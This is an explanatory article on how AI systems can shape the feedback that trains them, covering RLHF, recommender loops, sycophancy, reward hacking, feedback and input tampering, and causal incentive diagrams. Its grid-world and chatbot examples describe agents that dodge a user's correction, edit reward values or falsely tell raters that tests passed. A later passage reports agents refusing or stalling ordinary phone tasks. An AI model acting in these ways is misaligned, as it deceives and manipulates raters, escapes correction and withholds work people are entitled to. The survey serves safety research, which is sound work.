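# Measuring an AI system's influence on the feedback that trains or instructs it

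## Where feedback comes from and how a system can affect it

Recommender systems and chatbots learn from their users through a feedback signal, which can consist of clicks, ratings, comparisons between answers, or instructions. The system's outputs also affect the people who supply the signal, so a system can help produce the data that later trains it. Researchers who study this effect try to measure its size and distinguish it from changes that would have happened anyway.

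A news site might use a model to order its front page. The model estimates how likely each reader is to click on each article and puts the likeliest ones on top. The site logs which articles the reader clicks on and which they skip, and the next version of the model trains on that log. A reader with no particular interest in crime might get four stories about a murder trial and click on one. The model then ranks crime stories higher for that reader and shows more of them. Two weeks later, the reader knows the defendants by name and wants to read the next story. The model's predictions have become more accurate, partly because it has better data about the reader and partly because the reader's interests have changed.

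Meta built a loop of the same kind for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the underlying chatbot. In each cycle, Meta logs conversations with the current version, itself a product of the loop, then filters them and passes a selection to trained annotators, who compare alternative replies and pick the more engaging one. Meta uses these choices to train the models that score the next chatbot during its training. It then gives the new chatbot to a random group of users, typically a tenth of the traffic, and checks for a week whether they talk to it more than a control group talks to the old one. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement.

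### Policy, reward and reinforcement learning

A policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that a system uses to choose what to do or say in a given situation. A reward is a number that scores the choice. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to make highly rewarded actions more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but after many trials it heats the room when the room is cold. The thermostat cannot change its target temperature. A recommender or a chatbot has no such fixed target, because its reward depends on the reactions of people who have been reading its output.

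A recommender's reward at each moment is usually a click or some other measure of engagement. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment, after everything the system has already shown them. A recommender that maximizes total clicks over a long period can therefore get more clicks by moving people toward tastes that are easier to serve. Common training methods nevertheless model preferences as a single fixed function.

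### How a chatbot learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates the reward from people's choices, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question.

The process starts with a language model that already follows instructions. Developers collect prompts, sample two or more answers to each, and ask people which answer they prefer. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT, this stage used about 33,000 prompts. Annotators often also indicate how strongly they prefer an answer. An early Anthropic interface had them do this on an eight-point scale, but Anthropic trained only on which answer they preferred.

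The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts these choices. The usual version rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each answer a hidden score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P over all the comparisons. Adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A high score therefore means that people preferred this sort of answer to the alternatives they were shown, all of which may have been wrong.

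In the last stage the language model itself trains against the reward model. The quantity to maximize is

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as. The number β sets the price of drifting. Without such a price the policy can wander into answers unlike anything the annotators compared, where the reward model's scores mean little. Lambert considers some of this over-optimization unavoidable, since the reward is only a learned approximation. Meta ran into it with its twelfth version. The reward model preferred that version's replies to its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, well above the usual 50 to 65%, yet the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%.

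Several methods can do the optimizing. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers from the current policy, makes those that score better than expected more probable and the others less so, and limits how much each update can change the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged, draws N answers to a prompt, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

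In standard RLHF, prompts come from a stored dataset, the answer to one prompt does not affect the next, and the reward model is typically frozen while the policy trains. The policy cannot influence anyone during such a run. It can do so between runs, when developers deploy the trained model, collect new prompts and ratings from its users, and train again. Meta's cycle works this way. Each run optimizes single replies to stored conversations, but those conversations come from recent users.

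### Points at which a system can affect its feedback

People can give feedback only on outputs they see. Developers prefer to collect comparisons of answers from the current model or closely related models, because such data trains the current model best. If every sampled answer to a medical question advises seeing a doctor, annotators can pick the most courteous one, but their comparisons won't record that they would have preferred an explanation.

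Feedback also depends on what the rater believes. A rater who cannot check a point of tax law may approve a false account of it because the account is fluent and cites a section number. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses such approval as a possible reason why chatbots so often sound authoritative when they are wrong.

A system can also gain approval without changing the rater's beliefs. One way is sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal, and that such ratings can favor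 agreeable answers. OpenAI made several other changes at the same time, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

A system can also change what the rater wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine a woman named Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, it may get more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by nagging her about her diet. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and sincerely reports that she is satisfied.

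Average ratings can change even if nobody changes their mind, because some users leave. Suppose a chatbot jokes constantly. Half of its 100 users approve of 90% of its answers and the other half approve of 30%, so overall approval is 60%. If 40 of the less approving users leave and the rest rate as often as before, approval rises to 80%. Meta's measure of engagement depth can be affected in the same way, since it averages only over users who engaged at all during the test week. A version that drove away the least active users would score higher on depth. Meta also tracks engagement breadth, which would reflect the loss because it averages over the whole group.

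A system can also affect feedback through the way the signal is recorded. One of the signals Nie and colleagues use to select training data is whether the user writes again within ten minutes. A character who breaks off a story just before the end will probably meet that criterion, and so will one whose reply annoys the user into complaining immediately.

Finally, an answer affects what the user asks next. A chatbot that ends its advice on sore knees by offering to draw up a running plan will get more requests for running plans. This effect matters more when the user's next message is itself training data. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on ordinary conversations, including feedback that users give in their own words, and recommends extending the method to a deployed model that updates continually.

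### Exploiting a faulty reward and changing its source

A policy can collect undeserved reward in two different ways, one of which appeared in a chatbot trained on user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Meta's assistant trained partly on the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the team built a reward model to predict which ones would. Users tended to leave hearts when they were ending a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. When the team put heavy weight on predicted hearts, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn, even though the user was continuing the conversation.

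The reward model did not change during training, and there is no sign that users' reasons for giving hearts changed. Training exploited a flaw in the reward model, which gave higher scores for a word associated with hearts even where the word made no sense. The flaw explains only part of the result. In a live trial, users gave this version 28% more hearts than the baseline. Han and colleagues found the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a more cheerful tone may well have pleased people. Meanwhile, the reward model's helpfulness score dropped by 16%.

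Suppose instead that the chatbot had convinced its users that a heart is the polite way to end any conversation. Users really would send the hearts, and the reward model would predict them correctly. The next reward model, trained on those hearts, would favor goodbyes even more. This would be feedback tampering, which means influencing how a reward function is trained or updated, for example through the people who give the feedback. Developers can correct a reward model that overrates the word "bye" by collecting new comparisons, but comparisons from people whom the system has already influenced will reproduce that influence, however many the developers collect.

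### Incentive, influence and harm

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise the score it receives in training. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that chatbots trained with RLHF probably have such an incentive, because without other constraints any means of winning an annotator's approval raises the score. A given chatbot may still not act on this incentive. The training data may contain too few cases in which influence raised the score, training may stop early or settle on another strategy that works well enough, or the model may lack the ability. The incentive also depends on the time span over which a system collects its reward. No recommender can get a user addicted with a single recommendation, so one that maximizes only the next click has less to gain from influencing users gradually than one that maximizes a year of clicks.

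A system can also influence people without having any incentive to do so. For example, a news page that lists articles in order of publication doesn't maximize anything, but its readers still form new opinions. Researchers measure influence against a stated baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise, and they disagree about which baseline to use.

Influence is also not always harmful. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of a tutoring system that uses reinforcement learning to choose the order of mathematics exercises. Its purpose is to change what students believe. A news recommender that keeps people informed changes their beliefs as well. Nearly every system in contact with people influences them, sometimes at their own request, as when someone asks a recommender to get them to study more mathematics. This is a problem for the proposal, made by some researchers, to count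 all intentional influence as manipulation and so avoid having to sort good changes from bad.

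## What counts as influence, and compared with what

To measure influence against a baseline, researchers first have to specify what about a person can change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues do this with a mathematical model they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP).

### A model of a person who can change

At each step of an ordinary Markov decision process, the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a. A fixed reward function scores every step.

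A DR-MDP adds a variable θ for the person's state, which determines the reward function, R_θ, that the person uses to judge a step. The system's action can change θ as well as the situation, s, so the person may later judge the same action in the same situation differently.

θ covers anything that affects the person's judgment, including beliefs and moods. This is broader than most people's idea of a preference. Someone who refuses a second breakfast has hardly changed their taste in food, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues agree that neither a full stomach nor a corrected belief should generally count as a change in the reward function. However, current methods of learning rewards from people can't reliably separate these things. They therefore take R_θ to be whatever the best available method would infer from the person at that moment.

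Over H steps the person passes through a sequence of states, θ_0 to θ_(H−1). Because chance plays a part, each policy produces a probability distribution over such sequences. The baseline is an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if

P(θ_0, …, θ_(H−1) | policy) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_(H−1) | inaction)

Any change from the person's natural course counts as influence, however small, and whether or not the person is better off for it. Here, a training objective gives an incentive for influence if and only if every policy that is optimal for that objective influences the person.

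Carroll, Foote and colleagues define an incentive for influence broadly enough to include side effects. For example, if an objective rewards a recommender only for being unpredictable, the best policy picks items at random, and a random feed may well change people's tastes compared with no feed at all. Under their definition, this objective gives an incentive for influence, even though changing people's tastes doesn't affect the score. They chose the broad definition because side effects can also do harm. Definitions based on causal diagrams exclude such cases.

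### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has one person, Bob, and an AI system. The system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob starts in his natural state and scores the system's actions as follows, with the scores for doing nothing taken from a mathematically identical example in the appendix.

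| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose that training maximizes the sum of Bob's scores, each given in the state he is in at the time. A recommender that maximizes clicks over a long period does roughly this. Showing conspiracy theories gives a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two, and 100 after three, while doing nothing gives 10, 20, and 30. The gap keeps widening after that. If the system plans over three or more steps, the best policy is to start influencing Bob immediately, so the objective gives an incentive for influence.

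A defender of this objective could reply that −100 understates how much Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist. For inaction to win, his opening score would have to be below −170 over three steps, or below −800 over ten. Carroll, Foote and colleagues answer that if natural Bob may exaggerate his objection in order to win, influenced Bob may exaggerate his enthusiasm, and neither has a reason to stop. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which is disputed in both economics and philosophy.

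Even if a single Bob judges all the steps, the ranking of policies still depends on which Bob it is. Over three steps, natural Bob scores inaction at 30 and constant conspiracy theories at −300, while influenced Bob scores them at −300 and 300. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

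Most people will side with natural Bob. The appendix, however, has an example with the same numbers and transitions about Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana rates a nudge −100, but once energized she rates it 100 and wants more nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would trust the influenced Diana, although others would say the system should respect her wish to be left alone.

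If natural Bob and energized Diana are the right judges, no formula that uses only the scores and transitions can pick the right judge in both cases. Someone modeling Diana alone can add missing facts by hand, such as that exercise is good for her. But a social media recommender affects people's hobbies, travel plans and party loyalties, and its designers can't write down in advance which changes are improvements. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight general objectives and find faults in all of them.

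### Choosing a baseline

Inaction is easy to define for Bob but harder to define for a news feed, which has to show something. In another example, about clickbait, Carroll, Foote and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, because a site that ranks by upvotes would probably show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Studies of social media have used other baselines, including posts in reverse chronological order, a different recommender, random recommendations and no platform at all.

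The choice of comparison can change both the size and the direction of the measured influence. In an invented example, a woman joins a news site in January, when a questionnaire puts her interest in crime stories at 20 out of 100. By June, her score has risen to 50. Suppose we also knew how she would have answered in June under other conditions.

| Baseline | Interest in crime under the baseline | Measured influence |
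|---|---|---|
| Her interest in January | 20 | +30 |
| No news site | 30 | +20 |
| Last year's recommender | 48 | +2 |
| Random articles from the site | 55 | −5 |

The random feed would have raised her interest in crime the most, because the site covered a murder trial all spring and a random selection would have included many crime stories. The recommender left her less interested in crime than the random feed would have.

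Using her January answer as the baseline attributes every later change in her answer to the recommender, including changes caused by what she heard about the trial from friends. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) include initial preferences among their baselines but call the idea very crude. A recommender that minimized this measure would try to stop people's preferences from changing at all.

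Comparing her with someone who never used the site avoids that problem, but it measures the effect of the whole site. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish the actions a model chooses from the product designers' decisions about how to frame options and ask for input. Taking the site away removes both. They cite a randomized study in which people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election followed less news and became less polarized. Because these people lost all of Facebook, the study doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ranking of posts.

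Replacing this year's model with last year's, while keeping the rest of the site the same, isolates the model's effect. Meta's weekly tests of its chatbots are comparisons of this kind. But they can miss gradual drift. If ten successive models each raise a reader's interest in crime by two points more than the model before, each test will show only a two-point rise, although the total is twenty.

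Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would ideally like to know how people's preferences would develop if they could look through all the available content and choose for themselves. Nobody can observe this, so the random recommender is a stand-in. Random selection removes the recommender's steering, but it still reproduces the mix of content on offer, as with the murder trial.

The same problem appears in their experiments with simulated users. They measure a shift by how much better the items users chose fit the users' current preferences than the baseline preferences. For a recommender trained only to maximize long-term engagement, the shift was 7.57 against users' initial preferences and 8.58 against the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. For a recommender also trained to limit such shifts, the figures were −0.93 and 0.71. The negative figure means that the chosen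 items fit users' initial preferences better than their current ones. The choice of baseline therefore changed the sign of the small shift but made little difference to the large one.

Kanwal and Tran would choose the baseline to fit the setting. An educational system, for instance, could be compared with a human tutor, with limits on how far it departs from what the tutor would do, both in total and at each step. They consider inaction too conservative a baseline. If a policy must be at least as good as inaction as judged by every self that a person might become, inaction always passes and is often the only policy that does. Their alternative allows a tutoring system to change its students, as a tutor is supposed to, but someone has to decide which tutor would be a good baseline.

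### Steering what a system learns about its goal

A system can also affect its feedback without changing anyone's preferences, for instance by choosing whom to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their reward function while acting on it, and defines two ways such learning can go wrong.

In one example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child will earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Both parents have already made up their minds. Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on what the child knows about the parents' answers.

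| What the child knows beforehand | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

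Learning is unriggable if the system's actions make no difference to the reward function it can expect to end up with, on average. Let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and P(R | h) the probability that the system gives to reward function R after that history. The average is

Σ_h P(h | policy) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R

and it must be the same for every policy, from any point onward. When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, asking either parent gives an even mixture of the two careers, so the child can't favor banking. When the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing a parent means choosing a career.

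Learning is uninfluenceable if the right reward function is a fact about the world, which the system's actions can reveal but cannot alter. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where μ ranges over the ways the world might be. If the parents agree, the world contains a single answer and either parent can reveal it. If they may disagree, consider the world in which the mother says "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, and one who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. No single value of P(R | μ) for that world fits both conclusions, so the learning is influenceable.

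Neither parent changes their mind in any of these cases. If θ stood for the parents' views, the child would have no influence under the DR-MDP definition, even though in the riggable case the child decides what the feedback will be. Similarly, a chatbot that asked for ratings only after conversations that went well would raise its average rating without changing anyone's opinion of it.

Riggable learning can lead a system to act against every goal it might have. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point, whichever career the child ends up with. A child who knows the parents' answers will still ask her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father yields only 1. Yet asking the father would have scored higher by both standards, with 10 instead of 9 by the banker's and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's.

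The system may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues simulated the example on a small grid, where an agent could walk to either parent to ask, or go straight to a pile of money or a stethoscope. The money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent learned not to ask. Until it had an answer, its reward was the average of the rewards for the two careers, so it earned 4.9 by taking the money. It would have earned −0.1 for the same behavior if it had been scored as a doctor.

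Even when a learning process is unriggable, an AI system can influence it to get an easier goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is meant to be a win for its own side. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals, so that its goal will be a win for its opponent. Either way there is a 50% chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the learning is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

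Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any such process uninfluenceable, using the same kind of baseline as the inaction policy. For example, a system that must maximize whatever reward is specified by a note in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it must instead maximize the reward that would have been specified had nobody switched it on. But somebody has to define in advance what would have happened and how the system can find out. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Developers who keep correcting a system with fresh ratings will therefore probably give it some opportunity to steer those corrections.

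## Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

Developers can sometimes work out before training whether an objective rewards influencing people. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what, and then follow the arrows. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict the behavior of systems trained to maximize a score.

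### How to read the diagram

A square stands for a decision the system makes. A diamond stands for a utility, which is a number the system tries to maximize, such as a reward. If there are several diamonds, the system maximizes the expected sum of their utilities. Circles, called chance nodes, stand for everything else, such as a user's opinions.

An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one thing may directly affect another. An arrow into a square means that the system has the information at the arrow's start when it decides. Some authors draw these information arrows as dotted lines. The system's policy can depend only on the information these arrows supply.

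The arrows in a causal diagram cannot form a loop, so an opinion that changes over time needs a separate node for each moment. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because an arrow from posts to opinions means only that posts may change opinions, while omitting it means that they have no direct effect.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues use the example of a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. The diagram has one square (the posts), one diamond (the clicks) and three circles (the user's original opinions, the recommender's model of those opinions, and the user's later opinions), connected by six arrows.

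| From | To | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Model of opinions | The model reflects what the user thought at the start |
| Model of opinions | Posts | The recommender consults the model when it chooses (information arrow) |
| Original opinions | Later opinions | People mostly keep the opinions they had |
| Posts | Later opinions | Reading posts may change the user's mind |
| Posts | Clicks | Some posts attract more clicks than others |
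| Later opinions | Clicks | What the user now thinks affects what they click on |

### Following the arrows

The paper's name for a system's reason to influence something is an instrumental control incentive. "Instrumental" means that the influence is a way of raising the score and not a goal in itself. In a diagram with a single decision, such an incentive over a variable X is possible if and only if a directed path runs

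decision → … → X → … → utility

with every arrow pointing forward.

In the recommender's diagram, arrows lead from the posts to the user's later opinions and to the clicks, but not to the original opinions or the model of them, so the recommender can't control either of those. The later opinions lead to the utility, because an arrow runs from them to the clicks. This completes the path posts → later opinions → clicks, so the recommender may have an incentive to change the user's opinions. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case posts that stir up strong emotions would raise the click rate.

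An earlier criterion, from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), required only the second half of the path. Under it, a system has an "intervention incentive" over anything it would benefit from setting if it could. The recommender would then have an incentive over the user's original opinions too, although it has no way to change them. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues object that a chess program would always have such an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, and they add the requirement that the path start at the decision.

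### What a path proves

The formal definition involves a thought experiment. Take a system that follows an optimal policy. Leave its decision as it is, but give X the value it would have had after some other decision, d. There is a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, some choice of d changes the expected score:

E[U with X as it would be after d | what the system observes] ≠ E[U | what the system observes]

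Suppose a recommender can show a user either political or apolitical posts. Political posts make the user angry, and apolitical posts leave them calm. The chance of a click depends on both the posts and the user's mood.

| | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 30% | 60% |
| Apolitical posts | 40% | 20% |

The recommender does best with political posts, which make the user angry and get clicks 60% of the time. If the same posts left the user as calm as apolitical posts would, the rate would be 30%. Because the two rates differ, the recommender has a control incentive over the user's mood. Statisticians call this kind of difference a natural indirect effect.

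If one number changes, so that calm users also click on political posts 60% of the time, the recommender still shows political posts and the user still gets angry. But the anger no longer raises the click rate, so the incentive is gone. The diagram stays the same because mood still affects clicks on apolitical posts.

The criterion gives a firm answer only when there is no path from the decision through X to the utility. If the decision can't affect X, or X can't affect the utility, then no choice of numbers will produce a control incentive. If there is a path, some numbers will produce one. The proof constructs a case in which the system chooses 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is set to 0. The system chooses 1 and scores 1. If X had the value it would have had after a choice of 0, the score would be 0. But the numbers in a real product may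 be quite different. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) concludes that a diagram alone can show the absence of such incentives but never their presence.

The diagram also doesn't show how large an incentive is. If calm users clicked on political posts 59% of the time, the incentive would still exist but would yield only one extra click per hundred posts. Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can't compare the strength of different incentives. That comparison requires estimating numbers such as these click rates.

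Everitt, Hutter and colleagues state that if every path from a variable to the utility passes through the system's own actions, the system's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. Suppose a chatbot asks a customer about their budget before it recommends a laptop, and the customer later rates the advice. If the stated budget affects the rating only through the recommendation, the chatbot has an incentive to get an accurate answer but no incentive to push the customer toward a higher figure. Seeking information can still be harmful, since a system could interrogate people against their will. The rule stops applying if naming a high budget makes the customer happier with an expensive laptop, because the diagram then needs an arrow from the budget straight to the rating.

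### Rocks and diamonds

In the recommender diagram, the user's opinions partly determine which posts earn clicks. A system that changes those opinions changes the standard by which it is scored. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study this problem in a small grid world, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

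reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The intended values are a = 1 and b = −1, but the agent starts with a mistaken reward function that rewards rocks instead. One square of the grid represents the user, and stepping on it corrects both values. Two other squares represent a and b, and standing on one of them switches its value between −1 and 1.

| | Value of a diamond (a) | Value of a rock (b) | What earns reward |
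|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −1 | 1 | Rocks |
| After a visit to the user | 1 | −1 | Diamonds |
| After tampering | 1 | 1 | Both |

With one rock and one diamond within reach, the agent can get at most 1 point per step under either of the first two settings. If it avoids the user and steps on the square for diamonds, it can get 2 points per step. A standard optimal agent tampers by setting both values to 1, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

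The diagram for this example has a node for the reward function at each moment, next to the node for the state of the grid. One path from the agent's first action is

action → next state of the grid → reward

and this is the path the designers want the agent to use, since users benefit from where the diamonds are. A second path is

action → next reward function → reward

and it exists because the agent's movements can change a and b, or prevent the user from correcting them. By the criterion, the agent may have an incentive to control its own reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note an exception for a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state, since there would be nothing to gain.

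We can call this tampering only if someone has specified which squares make up the reward function, since to the agent they are like any other squares. The designers also have to state the conditions under which they expect the reward function to become the right one. In the grid, the agent must not walk around the user or visit the squares that hold the values. The equivalent conditions for a chatbot are much harder to write down, because its users are supposed to learn from it, and what they learn may change their ratings.

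### Tampering with rewards, feedback and inputs

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs. Their first category includes feedback tampering and direct changes to the program that computes the reward.

In a modified version of the grid that illustrates input tampering, the agent sees only four squares near it, and the reward function receives the same view. The agent can now visit a square that adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The fake diamond stays in view as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible squares with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. The values of rocks and diamonds never change, but the reward function receives false information. In the diagram, the path runs from the action to the way the grid appears, then to the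 observation and the reward.

The table adds an invented example of each for a chatbot that learns from people's ratings.

| Type of tampering | In the grid | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Direct change to the reward function | The agent steps on a square that holds a value | The chatbot edits the program that computes its reward |
| Feedback tampering | The agent walks around the user to avoid being corrected | The chatbot persuades users to approve of answers they would have rejected, and their ratings train the next reward model |
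| Input tampering | The agent covers its view with fake diamonds | The chatbot tells a rater that its code passed tests it never ran |

Whether a repair works can depend on the type of tampering. New ratings from people who never used the chatbot could correct a reward model that had learned from persuaded users. Such ratings wouldn't help much against the false report about the tests, because new raters who read the same report would believe it too.

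In the second grid, an agent that deceives its reward function also makes it harder for itself to navigate, because it sees the same fake diamonds. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that this disincentive disappears when the agent and the reward function have separate observations. This is usually the case for chatbots. A chatbot that misleads a rater about its code can still see the code itself.

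The criterion can't flag an exploit like the one that led Meta's assistant to repeat its goodbyes, which involved no tampering. In a diagram, the undeserved reward comes through the path the developers intended, from action to conversation to reward, and the criterion doesn't distinguish good and bad uses of that path.

### Influence without an incentive

Suppose the recommender's posts also keep the user up at night, and that tired users click as often as rested ones. The diagram then has an arrow from posts to sleep but none from sleep to clicks. The recommender has no control incentive over the user's sleep, yet every policy that maximizes clicks may ruin it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from their definition.

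Removing a causal path from a system's objective can remove the incentive to influence someone, but the influence may continue as a side effect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) gives the example of a user for whom the most interesting content, judged by their present worldview, would also radicalize them. A recommender scored only on that worldview would have no incentive to radicalize the user, but would still do so by recommending that content. In the paper, the safety of removing an incentive therefore depends on "stability", which means that the variable stays safe when the system isn't trying to control it. A single counterexample can disprove stability, but proving it is much harder, and the paper treats it as an empirical matter of degree. Political preferences might be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many competing campaigns.

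Carroll, Foote and colleagues say this problem is why their broader definition, which compares optimal policies with inaction, includes side effects. That definition would count the lost sleep if every optimal policy caused it and an inactive system didn't.

The broader definition doesn't include every control incentive, however. In the earlier example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the system plans over two steps, its best plan is to do nothing, which scores 10 + 10 = 20. This is the inaction policy, so there is no incentive for influence in the broader sense. There is a control incentive under the narrower definition, if the choice of a two-step plan is treated as one decision. If the system did nothing but Bob still became a conspiracy theorist after the first step, the score would be 10 − 100 = −90. Bob's state matters to the score and the system can affect it,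 so the system has a control incentive, in this case to leave Bob as he is. A developer needs the broader definition to find out whether a system will change people, and can use the narrower one to help identify which part of the objective makes their opinions worth controlling.

### Where the diagram comes from

These conclusions depend on the arrows being right. Everitt, Carey and colleagues point out that many arrows follow from the system's design, because its developers know what information it receives and what it is scored on. But the design doesn't show whether posts change people's opinions. Causal relationships that change over time are also hard to show in a diagram.

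Ordinary usage data often can't show which way an arrow should point. If people who see many political posts have stronger political opinions, the posts may have strengthened those opinions, or the recommender may have sent more political posts to people who already held them. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, give an example with the season, rain, a lawn sprinkler and a slippery pavement. A graph in which the slippery pavement causes the rain can match the statistics as well as the sensible one. Experiments, such as assigning posts at random, can help, but Kaddour and colleagues warn that some causal assumptions can't be tested with any data. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, write that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

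A diagram can also mislead by separating variables that change together in practice. Suppose a developer removes every path from posts through opinions to the score but leaves one through the user's mood. If the posts that improve the score by changing moods also change opinions, the system will still change opinions. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive over one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

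Researchers have tried to infer diagrams from data instead of drawing them by hand. *Discovering Agents* (2022) provides algorithms that infer a graph from the results of causal experiments and identify which parts are an agent's decisions and utilities. The experiments have to intervene on the system and its environment, so logs of normal use aren't enough.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem on recovering causal structure from an agent's behavior. Regret is the difference between the best possible expected score and the one the agent gets. Suppose an agent's regret stays below some small number δ however an experimenter alters individual parts of the environment or hides information from the agent. In almost all diagrams that meet certain conditions, its responses then determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility, and the model is exact if δ is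 zero. But the theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environmental variables that affect the utility. This rules out the path from posts through opinions to clicks, so the theorem can't be used to find the recommender's incentive to change opinions.

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) automates another part of the work with an algorithm that adds utility nodes to a causal graph and connects them to the right variables. Someone still has to supply the graph, which is the difficult part when the variables are people's opinions.

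Language models can also draw the diagrams. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, had models write a diagram of each task before acting, consult it at every step and revise it as they learned more. On a test with 4,050 cases of risky code, an agent based on GPT-4o refused 47% of the time with this method, compared with 31% when a prompt just told it to put safety first. However, some agents using the method completed up to 14% fewer ordinary phone tasks, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages.

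These results don't show that the models' diagrams were correct. The software checked them for loops, disconnected parts and other structural errors, but could not check whether an arrow matched a real cause. Writing a diagram, correct or not, may have helped by making the model reason about consequences. Hahm and colleagues tested for harmful actions such as leaking private data, but not for influence on the people who rate or instruct the model.

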